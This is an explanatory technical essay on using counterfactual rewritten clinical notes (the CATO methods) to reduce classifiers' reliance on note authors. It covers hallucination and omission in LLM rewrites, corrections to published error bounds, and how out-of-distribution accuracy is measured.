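In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced the editors with a program. For each word that strongly predicted the label, the program searched for two reviews with opposite labels that were nearly identical apart from that word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book." If the match was close enough, the program treated the word as a cause of the label, swapped it for an antonym wherever it appeared, and reversed the label.

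Reversing the label of a clinical note would be hard. "Furosemide" has no antonym, and turning a heart-failure patient into one without heart failure would mean changing the symptoms, drugs, test results and hospital course consistently. Changing the author leaves these details unchanged, but it only breaks links between the label and the author, whereas reversing the label can also break links with features that nobody has thought of.

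Automatic rewriting was also poor at the time. Kaushik's group compared the human edits with those of programs that turned positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. On Amazon reviews, a neural network trained with the human edits was 4.9 to 21.5% more accurate than one trained with the programs' edits. Language models have improved greatly since then, and newer methods use them to rewrite whole passages. *CoBA* (2025) has a language model break a text into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then changes some of the statements and has the model write a new text from the edited set.

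### The blood-pressure case

A fluent rewrite can still be wrong about the patient. Suppose Dr. Beth usually sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, while her colleague Dr. Cole rarely records one. If a program learns Dr. Beth's style from her notes alone, most of the readings it learns from will be high. When it rewrites one of Dr. Cole's notes in her style, it may insert a reading of 165/95 for a patient whose blood pressure was 118/76.

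Feder and colleagues use this case, without the names and numbers, to show how a naive rewrite fails. The program treats characteristics of Dr. Beth's patients as part of her style. She records blood pressure whatever it is, so she would have written 118/76 for this patient.

The error is especially harmful if the classifier is meant to detect hypertension. The patient's label is "no", but the rewritten note contains a reading of 165/95. Training on enough notes like this would teach the classifier to ignore high readings, which are the evidence it should use.

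The remedy is auxiliary data, written M, such as the vital signs in the hospital's other records. If the program can look up the patient's real blood pressure, or at least learn from Dr. Beth's notes on patients with normal blood pressure, it is less likely to make up a high one.

### What the records have to explain

Let X(c) be the note that caregiver c would have written. Its distribution over all the hospital's patients can be worked out from c's real notes:

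$$P\big(X(c)\big)=\sum_m P(X\mid C=c,\,M=m)\;P(M=m)$$

Suppose M records only whether a patient's blood pressure is high. It is high for 90 of Dr. Beth's 100 patients but for only 30% of patients in the whole hospital. A high reading appears in 90% of her notes. The formula gives her notes on patients with high blood pressure a total weight of 30% and her other notes a total weight of 70%. It therefore correctly predicts that 30% of her notes would contain a high reading if she wrote about every patient in the hospital.

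This calculation relies on an assumption called strong ignorability. Its first part, $X(c)\perp C\mid M$, means that among patients with the same records, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what any given caregiver would write about them, so the assignment is as good as random.

The assumption fails if caregivers choose patients for reasons missing from the records. For example, Dr. Beth may take on patients who look frail, even though their laboratory results and medications are the same as other patients'. Her notes will mention frailty more often, and the method will treat this as part of her style. It may then describe Dr. Cole's sturdier patients as frail when it rewrites their notes.

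The second part of the assumption, coverage, is that every caregiver has seen every kind of patient, that is, $P(C=c\mid M=m)>0$ for every c and m. In the example, Dr. Beth's 10 patients with normal blood pressure represent 70% of the hospital's patients. If she had seen no such patients, we couldn't tell from her notes whether she records normal readings or only high ones. The paper's formal statement requires only that every kind of patient exists, $P(m)>0$, which is weaker than the formula needs. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the stronger requirement later, when they explain that without it there would be no real notes to sample for some combinations of caregiver and records.

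The two parts of the assumption are hard to satisfy together. Using more records makes random assignment within each group more plausible, but it also makes the groups smaller. Ten yes-or-no items already divide patients into 1,024 groups, and the average author in MIMIC-III wrote only 571 notes.

Because there are too few matching notes to use the formula directly, Feder and colleagues assume that each caregiver has a function $\tau_c(x,m)$ that turns an existing note x, with the patient's records m, into that caregiver's version. The method can then use Dr. Beth's notes on some patients to estimate what she would have written about similar ones. If she has never seen a certain kind of patient, one can't confirm from her notes that her style carries over to such patients.

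The paper proposes checking the rewrites against Dr. Beth's real notes where she has seen the same kind of patient. Researchers take notes they kept out of training, rewrite them in her style, and use a two-sample test to estimate whether the rewrites and her real notes could have come from the same distribution. Because the test compares whole collections, it could miss a program that mixed up facts between patients with similar records.

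### CATO B: rewriting with matched notes

Feder and colleagues describe two versions of their method, CATO ("Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization"). One version, CATO B, produces readable text. To rewrite Dr. Cole's note on a heart-failure patient, a program looks for notes by Dr. Beth on other heart-failure patients with similar records. It puts these notes and Dr. Cole's into a prompt that instructs a large language model to rewrite his note in the style of hers. The rewritten note goes into the training set with the original patient's label.

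Matching helps with the blood-pressure problem because the example notes now come from patients with similar blood pressure. They no longer all contain high readings, so the language model is less likely to copy one. But the algorithm as written uses the records only to choose example notes for the prompt. If Dr. Cole's note has no reading, the language model still has to leave it out or invent one. It might write 120/80, which is plausible but isn't the patient's reading. Adding the patient's own vital signs to the prompt would solve this, and the paper's general description of $\tau_c$ allows for it.

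The published results for CATO B come from restaurant reviews. The label was whether the overall rating was good, and a feature called food-mention, which records whether a review discusses the food, stood in for the caregiver. For each review, the researchers looked for others with the same food and overall ratings but a different value of food-mention, and had GPT-4 rewrite the original accordingly. This produced 2,537 rewritten reviews from 1,000 training reviews. Accuracy rose from 64% to 75% on the version of the data with a spurious correlation.

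It isn't entirely clear what GPT-4 was responding to. The example prompt in the paper's appendix is a request for a review with the same scores as the comparison review for ambiance, food, noise and service. It contains no instruction to add or remove remarks about the food, or to be more or less concise. GPT-4 may have inferred the difference from the comparison review. Reviews are also much shorter than discharge summaries and contain fewer facts to lose.

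### CATO A: borrowing another patient's change

CATO A, which produced the main clinical results, works on vectors instead of text. (One sentence in the paper attaches the letter B to this version, but the algorithm and the experiments call it A.) It uses the fact that most patients have several notes from one stay:

1. A language model turns every note into a vector.
2. The researchers take a patient, say Ruth, whose last progress note and discharge summary are both by Dr. Cole.
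3. They look for a similar patient, Omar, whose last progress note is also by Dr. Cole but whose discharge summary is by Dr. Beth. The two patients must have the same label and similar medications and laboratory results.
4. They subtract the vector of Omar's progress note from the vector of his discharge summary.
5. They add this difference to the vector of Ruth's progress note. The sum is the estimate for the discharge summary that Dr. Beth would have written about Ruth.

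Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first measures how much evidence of heart failure the note contains, and the second measures how closely the note follows Dr. Beth's template.

| | Progress note | Discharge summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | (2, 1), Dr. Cole | (3, 5), Dr. Beth | (1, 4) |
| Ruth, real notes | (2.5, 1), Dr. Cole | (3.5, 2), Dr. Cole | (1, 1) |
| Ruth, estimate for Dr. Beth | (2.5, 1), Dr. Cole | (3.5, 5) | (1, 4), from Omar |

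Both of Ruth's discharge vectors, (3.5, 2) and (3.5, 5), go into training with the same label. They differ only in the number for the template, which should make the classifier rely less on that number. We can also estimate Dr. Cole's version of Omar's summary by adding Ruth's change under Dr. Cole to Omar's progress note, which gives (3, 2). Real vectors from PubMedBERT have 768 numbers, and a doctor's style is probably spread over many of them.

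The subtraction works only if the same person wrote both progress notes. If a third doctor with a template score of 4 had written Omar's progress note, Omar's change would be (1, 1). The estimate for Ruth would then be (3.5, 2), which is the same as Dr. Cole's real summary and nothing like Dr. Beth's style.

This requirement also limits how many patients the method can use. Researchers have to know who wrote both notes, and MIMIC-III may not record this for every discharge summary. Patients without a suitable match get no counterfactual note. The training set therefore only approximates the full average over all patients and caregivers, and it favours common kinds of patient.

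### If the matched patient's illness changes

CATO A assumes that

$$x_i(c)=x_{i,\text{pre}}+\rho(c,m_i)$$

where $x_{i,\text{pre}}$ is the vector of the progress note and $\rho$ is a change that depends only on the new caregiver and the patient's records. Feder and colleagues call this the constant-effect assumption and take it from difference-in-differences, a method in economics. A well-known example is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. They compared the change in employment in the two states, on the assumption that it would have been the same without the raise.

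Economists usually need this assumption to hold only for the average of each group. CATO A needs it to hold for individual patients, because it takes the change from one patient and adds it to another. Under the formula, any two patients with the same records and the same new caregiver have exactly the same change.

Now suppose Omar's heart failure got worse after his last progress note. His discharge vector is (5, 5) instead of (3, 5), so his change is (3, 4), and the estimate for Ruth becomes (5.5, 5), which describes a patient much sicker than Ruth ever was. The method can't separate the change due to Dr. Beth from the change due to Omar's worsening heart failure.

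Ruth's heart-failure label would still be right. The error would do more damage if Omar had caught pneumonia in hospital and the researchers used the same vectors to train a pneumonia classifier. If they had matched the two patients on heart failure only, Ruth's vector would contain signs of pneumonia while her pneumonia label was negative.

Averaging over several matched patients helps if such changes are accidental. With three more matches whose evidence of heart failure rose by 1 each, the average rise would be 1.5 and the estimate for Ruth would be 4 instead of 5.5, closer to the correct value of 3.5. But averaging doesn't help if Dr. Beth takes over patients because they are getting worse. Most of her matched patients would then have deteriorated, and the method would add that deterioration to its estimates for other patients as part of her style. Matching on laboratory results from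 both the day of the progress note and the day of discharge would remove some of this error.

A doctor's omissions cause a similar problem. Suppose Omar has a history of hypertension, which Dr. Cole's progress note mentions and Dr. Beth's summary leaves out. Omar's change then includes removing hypertension. If Ruth never had hypertension, adding his change to her vector removes hypertension that was not there, and the result may not correspond to any note a doctor could write. So the two patients would have to match on hypertension as well.

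Researchers can test the assumption on patients whose summaries Dr. Beth wrote. They would take two of her patients with similar records, compute the change from progress note to summary for the first, add it to the second's progress note, and measure how far the result is from the second's real summary. A large error would mean that the records leave out something important about what happened between the progress note and the summary.

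### What follows from matching on the label

Both versions of CATO include the label among the records used for matching. The condition influences which caregiver sees the patient and what goes into the note, so without matching on the label, the assignment of caregivers would not be as good as random. Also, if Ruth has heart failure and her match does not, the method could remove the evidence of her disease while keeping her label.

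Every caregiver must therefore have seen patients with and without the condition. In the 400-patient example, doctor B wrote notes on only 20 ill patients, but matching must estimate B's note for each of doctor A's 180 ill patients. Each of B's 20 notes has to serve as a model nine times on average, just as reweighting gave these notes nine times the weight of common ones. An odd phrase in one of the 20 can spread to about nine other notes, all labeled "ill". If B had seen no ill patients, matching would fail completely, as would reweighting.

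Matching on the label can also make the medical evidence look more reliable than it is. In the same example, a medical sign is present in 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones. Suppose a language model is given example notes in which the sign is common among ill patients and rare among well ones, and it then includes the sign in every note it rewrites about an ill patient and omits it from every note it rewrites about a well one. Half of the 800 training notes are real and half are rewritten, so the sign appears in 87.5% of the notes on ill patients and 12.5% of those on well ones. A classifier trained on these notes would no longer rely on the author, but it would give a patient with the sign an 87.5% probability of illness, when the true figure is 75%.

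If caregivers choose the labels themselves, patients with the same label may not have the same illness. For example, the Canadian family doctors coded their own visits. If one doctor uses the vague code 799 freely and another uses it only when nothing else fits, their patients could be matched despite having different illnesses. The rewrite would then combine one illness with evidence of another.

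### The pneumonia note

The paper's appendix contains a discharge summary invented by GPT-4 and a terse rewrite of it, which show how much a change of style can remove. Both versions give the diagnosis of pneumonia under its own heading and list the same three drugs: levofloxacin, acetaminophen and albuterol. They are equally good training examples for a pneumonia classifier.

A hypertension classifier would benefit much less from the rewrite, which drops the only mention of hypertension. Neither version lists a drug for high blood pressure, so no evidence of the condition remains. The rewritten note would still carry the label "hypertension", and the classifier could only fit that label by using something else in the note, such as the words "middle-aged man", the pneumonia or the terse style. Relying on the style would bring back the dependence on the author that the method is meant to remove.

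The rewrite also omits other details, including the physical therapy and the plan to repeat the chest X-ray after a week. It leaves shortness of breath out of the history but keeps it in the instructions for the albuterol inhaler. In the original, the patient should avoid strenuous activity until his doctor clears him, but in the rewrite he should avoid it until he feels better.

Feder and colleagues observe that the rewrite gives less detail about the treatment. From their own reading, they judge the quality of such text satisfactory, but they recommend a systematic comparison with rewrites by people, which they had not done. They think bias in the rewritten notes matters only if it harms the final classifier. That is reasonable for judging the method as a whole, but testing the classifier on some conditions, such as pneumonia, can't rule out harm to its predictions of others, such as the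 hypertension missing from the rewrite.

A real doctor with a terse style might well have left out the hypertension. If so, a rewrite that omits it is a good counterfactual note but a bad training example for finding conditions in text, because its label still includes hypertension. Researchers could tell the language model to keep every medical fact and change only the wording. The label would then be right, but the rewrite would be less like the other doctor's real notes.

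### Do rewritten notes keep the medical facts?

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small language models rewrite 4.6 million notes from the MIMIC databases. They split a sample of the original and rewritten notes into individual statements and used a larger model, Gemini 2.5, to compare them. Precision is the share of the rewrite's statements that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original's statements that the rewrite keeps.

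| Model | Notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | whole sample | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | long notes, rewritten in one piece | 90.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | long notes, rewritten in chunks | 86.8% | 79.4% |
| Mistral | whole sample | 97.2% | 81.2% |
| Mistral | long notes, rewritten in one piece | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Mistral | long notes, rewritten in chunks | 93.8% | 77.9% |

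The models lost facts much more often than they invented them. Rewriting long notes (more than 2,000 words) in chunks of about 150 words kept many facts that would otherwise have been lost, but it led to more inventions because the model did not have access to the rest of the note. Many discharge summaries are close to 2,000 words. The models also misread clinical context, made up names and dates, and confused blood pressure with respiration rate.

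Whether these losses matter depends on the task. Liu and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on rewritten notes. These classifiers predicted death in hospital and readmission about as well as classifiers that used the originals, but F1 for billing codes fell by 4 to 10%. A code can depend on a single mention of a disease, as the hypertension label does in the pneumonia note, while the risk of death depends on the patient's overall state.

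Imperfect rewrites can still be useful alongside the real notes. When the group added Mistral's chunk-by-chunk rewrites to the original training set, F1 on real notes rose from 3.6% to 10.4% for 391 rare codes, but only from 56.4% to 57.0% for all codes together. This supports the general idea of training on rewritten notes with their original labels. But the group instructed the models to write "high-quality" text, not to imitate particular caregivers, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting removes a dependence on the author. The models were also small and fairly old. A frontier model would probably keep more of the facts, although two other open models the group tried gave similar results.

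Rewriting a terse note in a detailed style carries the opposite risk, that the model will invent facts. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) examined 501 medical texts from the web that a language model had rephrased. Another model checked them for invented facts, altered negations and changed clinical relations. People then reviewed every case flagged for invented facts and confirmed most of them. When the source contained little information, the rewriting model sometimes produced a fluent clinical story that had no basis in it. A program that rewrites Dr. Cole's two-line summary as a full page by Dr. Beth could invent details in the same way.

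*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to check each generated note against the facts it should contain and correct it where necessary. The check can run several times, each time reviewing the previous round's result.

Such checks detect additions better than omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They gave the transcripts and notes to language models in eight set-ups and counted how often the flawed copy got a lower score than the accurate one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was removed. Rewording the instructions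 and letting several models vote did not solve the problem.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. One version of this procedure detected only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of accurate notes. Another detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of accurate ones.

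A counterfactual note should be somewhat easier to check, because the original note is available for comparison. But Fox and colleagues describe an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which language models found deletions much harder to detect than insertions even when given both the original and the edited text. Human reviewers seem to have less trouble with omissions, since physicians in another study that the group cites caught them about as often as factual errors. It is therefore still worth having clinicians read a sample of the rewrites.

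Repetition in notes offers some protection, because if a rewrite drops one mention of a disease, the classifier may still find another. In the accurate notes that Fox's group used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the clinically critical ones. The pneumonia note, however, mentioned hypertension only once.

For training a classifier, it may be enough to check the evidence for the label. A program could check whether each rewritten note still contains evidence of hypertension, which is much more specific than checking whether anything is missing. But if Dr. Beth often leaves out hypertension, discarding the notes that fail would leave only versions in which she mentions it, and the classifier would learn that patients don't have it when she doesn't mention it. This is harmless if the task is to find the conditions that a note mentions, but it would cause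 missed diagnoses if the task is to diagnose the patient.

None of these checks works on the vectors from CATO A, because there is no text to read. Researchers can compare the vectors with those of real summaries, but they can't check directly whether Ruth's hypertension is still there.

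## When do counterfactual notes need less data than reweighting?

With unlimited data and perfect rewrites, reweighting and counterfactual notes both find the best classifier for the unconfounded distribution. With limited data, counterfactual notes do better if author and condition are strongly correlated and the rewrites are accurate. Feder and colleagues support this claim with two error bounds and a simulation. Both bounds contain a mistake as published, but the claim still holds.

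### How many notes a weighted sample is worth

Because reweighting relies heavily on a few notes, its estimates vary more from sample to sample than ordinary averages do. The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of notes. Suppose the errors on individual notes have variance s² and are unrelated to the weights. An ordinary average over n notes has variance s²/n, and a weighted average over N notes has variance s²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting the two equal gives

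$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{N}{\overline{w^2}}$$

The second step uses the fact that these weights average 1. With the 90/10 split between doctors A and B, 90% of the notes have a weight of 0.56 and the other 10% have a weight of 5. The mean squared weight is

$$0.9\times\left(\tfrac{0.25}{0.45}\right)^2+0.1\times 5^2=0.28+2.5=2.78$$

so 1,000 notes are worth 1,000/2.78 = 360. With a 99/1 split, the rare notes have a weight of 50:

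$$0.99\times\left(\tfrac{0.25}{0.495}\right)^2+0.01\times 50^2=0.25+25=25.25$$

The mean squared weight is now 25.25, so the 1,000 notes give only about as much precision as 40 equally weighted ones. Almost all of the 25.25 comes from the ten or so notes with rare combinations. In general, if A sees a share a of the ill patients and B sees the same share of the well ones, the mean squared weight is 1/(4a(1 − a)).

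| Split | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 notes are worth | Standard error for the classifier that follows the medical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 90/10 | 2.78 | 360 | 2.3 points |
| 99/1 | 25.25 | 40 | 6.9 points |

Survey statisticians use the same calculation when some groups are underrepresented among their respondents. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, calls the factor by which the sample shrinks Kish's design effect. It notes that the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome.

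That assumption often fails here, because a classifier that relies on the author makes most of its mistakes on the rare combinations. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another. With the 90/10 split, 1,000 notes are worth about 770 for measuring the error of a classifier that is wrong only about A's ill patients, but about 235 if it is wrong only about B's ill patients, which is the kind of failure reweighting is supposed to reveal.

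Large weights can also make training fail. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, simulated points in two dimensions and trained classifiers with the correct weights. When the training points were spread 0.3 times as widely as the target points, the classifier's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. When they were spread 0.75 times as widely, training succeeded fairly quickly.

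### The two bounds

An error bound gives a ceiling on a classifier's true error, based on its measured error and a margin for bad luck in the sample. For reweighting, Feder and colleagues adapt a result by Cortes and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{P_\perp}(h)\;\le\;\hat R_w(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The left side is the classifier's error in the unconfounded distribution, and $\hat R_w(h)$ is its weighted error on the N training notes. In the original result, $d_2$ is the mean squared weight and $d_\infty$ is the largest possible weight. Both grow with the correlation between author and condition, so reweighting needs more notes for the same margin when that correlation is stronger.

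For counterfactual notes, the bound is Lemma 2 of the paper:

$$R_{P_\perp}(h)\;\le\;\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac1K\sum_{c}d_1(c)+\lambda_{\text{aug}}$$

Here $\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)$ is the average error over every caregiver's version of every patient's note. The square root again accounts for an unlucky sample, but N is the number of patients, so adding versions of a note does not shrink this term. The distance $d_1(c)$ compares the distribution of estimated notes for caregiver c with the distribution of notes c would have written. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of notes. The last term, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$, is meant to cover any remaining harm from training on inaccurate notes.

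The correlation between author and condition does not appear in the second bound. Inaccurate rewriting does, and more patients will not reduce that part of the margin. With 1,000 patients, 95% confidence and perfect counterfactual notes, the margins are:

| Split | Reweighting | Perfect counterfactual notes |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 8.0 points | 5.5 points |
| 90/10 | 14.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 99/1 | 53.9 points | 5.5 points |

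The comparison is slightly unfair to reweighting, as the first row shows. With a 50/50 split every weight is 1, so reweighting changes nothing and should do no worse than an ordinary average. The 2.5-point gap arises because the two bounds come from different inequalities. The growth down the column is due to the correlation.

Two upper bounds alone can't show that one method is better, since either bound could be much too high. Cortes and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. Under certain conditions, there is at least about a 0.1% chance that the weighted error of at least one classifier in the collection will be wrong by $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4N)}$ or more. This is 2.1 points for the 90/10 split and 7.8 points for the 99/1 split. The result is weak because the guaranteed probability is so low, but it confirms that the mean squared weight matters.

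Both bounds apply to a single classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, but training chooses among many, which widens the margins. For a finite collection of classifiers, Cortes and colleagues add the logarithm of its size to log(1/δ), and $d_2$ multiplies that logarithm too.

### The divergence has the wrong direction

Feder and colleagues define $d_2$ as a measure of how far the training data are from a population in which author and condition are independent. Such measures, called Rényi divergences, depend on which distribution comes first. The bound needs the first expression below, but the paper prints the second:

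$$\sum_{y,c}\frac{\big(P(y)P(c)\big)^2}{P(y,c)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{y,c}\frac{P(y,c)^2}{P(y)P(c)}$$

Cortes and colleagues prove that the mean squared weight equals the divergence of the target distribution from the training distribution, which is the first expression. A rare combination adds a large term to this expression because its small P(y, c) is in the denominator, but it adds almost nothing to the second expression.

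For the 90/10 split, the printed formula gives (2 × 0.45² + 2 × 0.05²)/0.25 = 1.64 instead of 2.78. For the 99/1 split, it gives 1.96 instead of 25.25. The formula's value can never exceed 2 in this example, even if A sees all of the ill patients and B sees all of the well ones, when reweighting fails completely.

The mistake makes reweighting look better than it is, so correcting the formula strengthens the argument for counterfactual notes. If the largest weight is also computed in the printed direction, the margin for the 99/1 split is 11.4 points instead of 53.9.

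### The last term of Lemma 2

The second mistake is more serious because it affects what the paper claims for its own method. In the main text, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$ is the unconfounded error of the best classifier for the augmented notes minus the unconfounded error of the best classifier for the unconfounded distribution. If the counterfactual notes are perfect, this difference is zero.

The proof in the appendix instead adds the error of the best unconfounded classifier on the augmented notes to its error in the unconfounded distribution. This follows a theorem with a similar sum in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). With perfect counterfactual notes, the sum is twice the error of the best classifier. In the two-doctor example, following the medical sign is wrong 25% of the time, so the sum, $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$, is 50 points and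 the bound is almost useless, however many patients the hospital has.

The lemma is false if we simply keep the difference. Suppose a program rewrites every note so that the sign appears for all ill patients and no well ones, instead of for 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones. Half of each doctor's notes contain the sign both before and after rewriting, so $d_1$ is zero. In both cases, the best classifier predicts illness when the sign is present and no illness when it is absent, so the difference is zero too. This classifier makes no errors on the rewritten notes, so with enough patients the lemma would imply a real error close to zero, but the real error is 25%.

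The lemma does not account for this because $d_1$ compares the notes without their labels. Another theorem by Ben-David and colleagues includes a term that measures how differently the text relates to the label in the two settings. In the example, a note with the sign always means illness after rewriting but only 75% of the time in reality, so the term is correctly 25 points. Researchers who test rewrites against real notes should compare them separately for ill and well patients.

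For perfect counterfactual notes, none of this is necessary. The average error over unlimited patients then equals the unconfounded error, so with N patients only the sampling margin $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$ remains. (The appendix allows only values of δ between 0.5 and 1, which would mean less than 50% confidence, but the standard one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the result for any δ.)

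In the two-doctor example, the correlation no longer matters because a classifier that predicts from the author alone gets one of each patient's two notes right and the other wrong. Its error is therefore exactly 50% in any sample, even if the original split was 99/1.

The conclusion therefore still holds for perfect counterfactual notes. Imperfect ones have an advantage only while their inaccuracy adds less to the margin than the large weights do. If the inaccuracy, including any mismatch with the labels, adds 5 points, reweighting reaches the same margin at about 2,800 notes for the 90/10 split and about 50,000 for the 99/1 split. These figures compare ceilings, so they can't predict when a real classifier would do better, but they show how much the answer depends on the correlation.

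The bound also takes the rewriting program as given, although researchers have to build it from the same notes. Feder and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they ignore this dependence to keep the analysis simple. The dependence matters most when some combinations of doctor and diagnosis are rare. With a 99/1 split and 1,000 notes, doctor B has written about 500 notes but only about five on ill patients. A program that can learn B's style from all 500 may still rewrite accurately, but CATO matches on the label, so it would have only those five as examples for 495 rewrites.

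### A simulation with eight caregivers

Feder and colleagues tested how accurate counterfactual notes need to be by simulating data for which the correct counterfactuals are known. Each simulated note was a list of 310 numbers. Ten represented the medical content and varied around a centre set by the patient's condition. The other 300 represented style and varied around a centre set by which of eight caregivers wrote the note.

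The simulation's design strongly favours reliance on style. The centres for the caregivers are 60 from the origin, while those for the two conditions are only 1/3 from it. Feder and colleagues chose these settings so that max-margin classifiers, which look for the widest gap between the two classes, would depend on the spurious features. The simulation is therefore a stress test, and it provides little evidence about how much real classifiers rely on who wrote a note.

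In a perfect counterfactual note, the medical numbers stay the same and the style numbers move the full distance from one caregiver's centre to another's. The researchers corrupted the notes by moving the style numbers only a fraction of that distance. The fraction varied randomly from note to note around a value λ of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 (unrelated to $\lambda_{\text{aug}}$). At λ = 0.2, a note supposedly by another caregiver was still much closer in style to its original author.

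In the first run, each training set had 600 examples, and the correlation between caregiver and condition ranged from none to very strong. Feder and colleagues measured this correlation by mutual information, which in bits would be 0.53 for the 90/10 split and 0.92 for the 99/1 split. They tested every classifier on unconfounded data. Accuracy with corrupted notes fell as the correlation grew, but they report that when the correlation was strong, even the most corrupted notes gave better results than both reweighting and ordinary training.

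The second run kept the correlation strong, at an average of 0.743 (similar to a 96/4 split between two doctors), and increased the number of training examples. It was repeated 15 times. The methods that used corrupted notes began to level off, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook the version with λ = 0.2. This fits the bounds, since more data reduces the error from large weights but not the error from inaccurate notes.

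The best accuracy any method reached in this run was 0.849, with λ = 0.3 and 1,999 examples. A classifier trained on the medical numbers alone reached 0.934, which Feder and colleagues give as the best possible average. Reweighting was therefore at least 8.5 points short at every size they plotted, although they write in the caption that it approaches optimal performance with large amounts of data.

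The corruption was also milder in one respect than the errors of real rewriting, because it changed only the style numbers and left the medical ones intact. The amount of corruption the classifiers tolerated therefore doesn't indicate how many lost or invented medical facts they could tolerate.

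## How is accuracy outside the training distribution measured?

Feder and colleagues could test their simulated classifiers on unconfounded data because they had generated the data themselves. A hospital has only its own staff's notes, in which author and condition are already linked. The usual test on such notes is a random split, in which researchers train on perhaps four fifths of the notes and count the right answers on the rest.

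### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose 90% of a hospital's notes have the usual pairing of author and condition, in which doctor A writes about an ill patient or doctor B about a well one. A classifier is right on 98% of these notes and on 40% of the others. If a share s of the test notes has the usual pairing, its accuracy is

$$98\%\times s+40\%\times(1-s)$$

| Test notes | Share with the usual pairing | Accuracy |
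|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 92.2% |
| Author and condition independent | 50% | 69.0% |
| Pairing reversed | 10% | 45.8% |

A random split puts the same mixture of notes into training and test, so it always gives a figure close to the first one. Testing on more notes narrows the 95% margin around 92.2% from 1.7 points with 1,000 notes to 0.5 points with 10,000, but that margin covers only chance variation in which notes are drawn from this hospital.

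The split can also lead researchers to choose the wrong classifier. Suppose a second classifier ignores the author and is right 84.4% of the time, whether or not a note has the usual pairing. The first classifier still scores higher on any test set in which more than 77% of the notes have that pairing.

Researchers who know who wrote each note can use a random split and separately score the test notes with unusual pairings of doctor and diagnosis. About 100 of 1,000 test notes would have such a pairing, which is enough to measure the 40% accuracy to within about 10 points. With a 99/1 split between the doctors, only about ten would, and the margin of error would be 30 points.

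If patients have several notes each, a random split can also put the same patient in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could then do well by recognising the patient. In the Canadian family practice, the average patient came about six times. If researchers put a random 70% of such visits into training, for a test visit by a patient with six visits there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting medical prediction models, specifies that no participant should appear in both sets.

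*Phenotyping antidepressant treatment response with deep learning in electronic health records* (Sheu, Magdamo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using one set of notes per patient. The researchers trained networks to judge from the notes whether a patient's depression had improved 4 to 12 weeks after starting an antidepressant. The best network had an AUC of 0.84 on 350 patients kept out of training. On 376 other patients, using notes from weeks 12 to 26, the networks had AUCs of about 0.75. Timing alone may not explain the drop, because the later patients also differed in other ways, such as being more likely to have a primary care doctor in the same health system. With so few patients, chance may also explain part of it. Both tests used notes from one health system, so they give little evidence of how the networks would perform on notes by unfamiliar authors elsewhere.

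### The same classifiers in different tests

Researchers have five main alternatives to a random split. They can hold some authors out of training, test at another hospital, deliberately change the link between source and label, simulate the data, or compare several authors' notes on the same patient. The results can differ greatly. Take the earlier example with doctors A and B and three medical signs, and compare a classifier that uses the author and the signs with one that uses the signs alone:

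| Test | Author and three signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, accuracy | 92.8% | 84.4% |
| New authors with unfamiliar habits, accuracy | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Patients assigned at random, accuracy | 70.3% | 84.4% |
| Assignment reversed, accuracy | 47.8% | 84.4% |
| Same patient, other doctor's note, predictions that change | 56.3% | 0% |

The second row assumes that the new authors' notes show neither doctor's habits, so both classifiers can use only the signs. In the last row, the first classifier's prediction changes whenever the three signs disagree, because the author then determines that prediction. A test at another hospital could give any of the accuracies in the table, depending on who writes the notes there and which patients they see.

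### Authors held out of training

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for testing classifiers under realistic changes of source. In one, a program reads Amazon product reviews and predicts the star rating, from one to five. None of the reviewers in the test set appear in the training set. The paper calculates accuracy for each reviewer and reports the 10th percentile, meaning the accuracy that the worst tenth of reviewers do not exceed. With ordinary training, the 10th percentile was 53.8% and the average was 71.9%. IRM (52.4%) and group DRO (53.3%) did not improve the 10th percentile.

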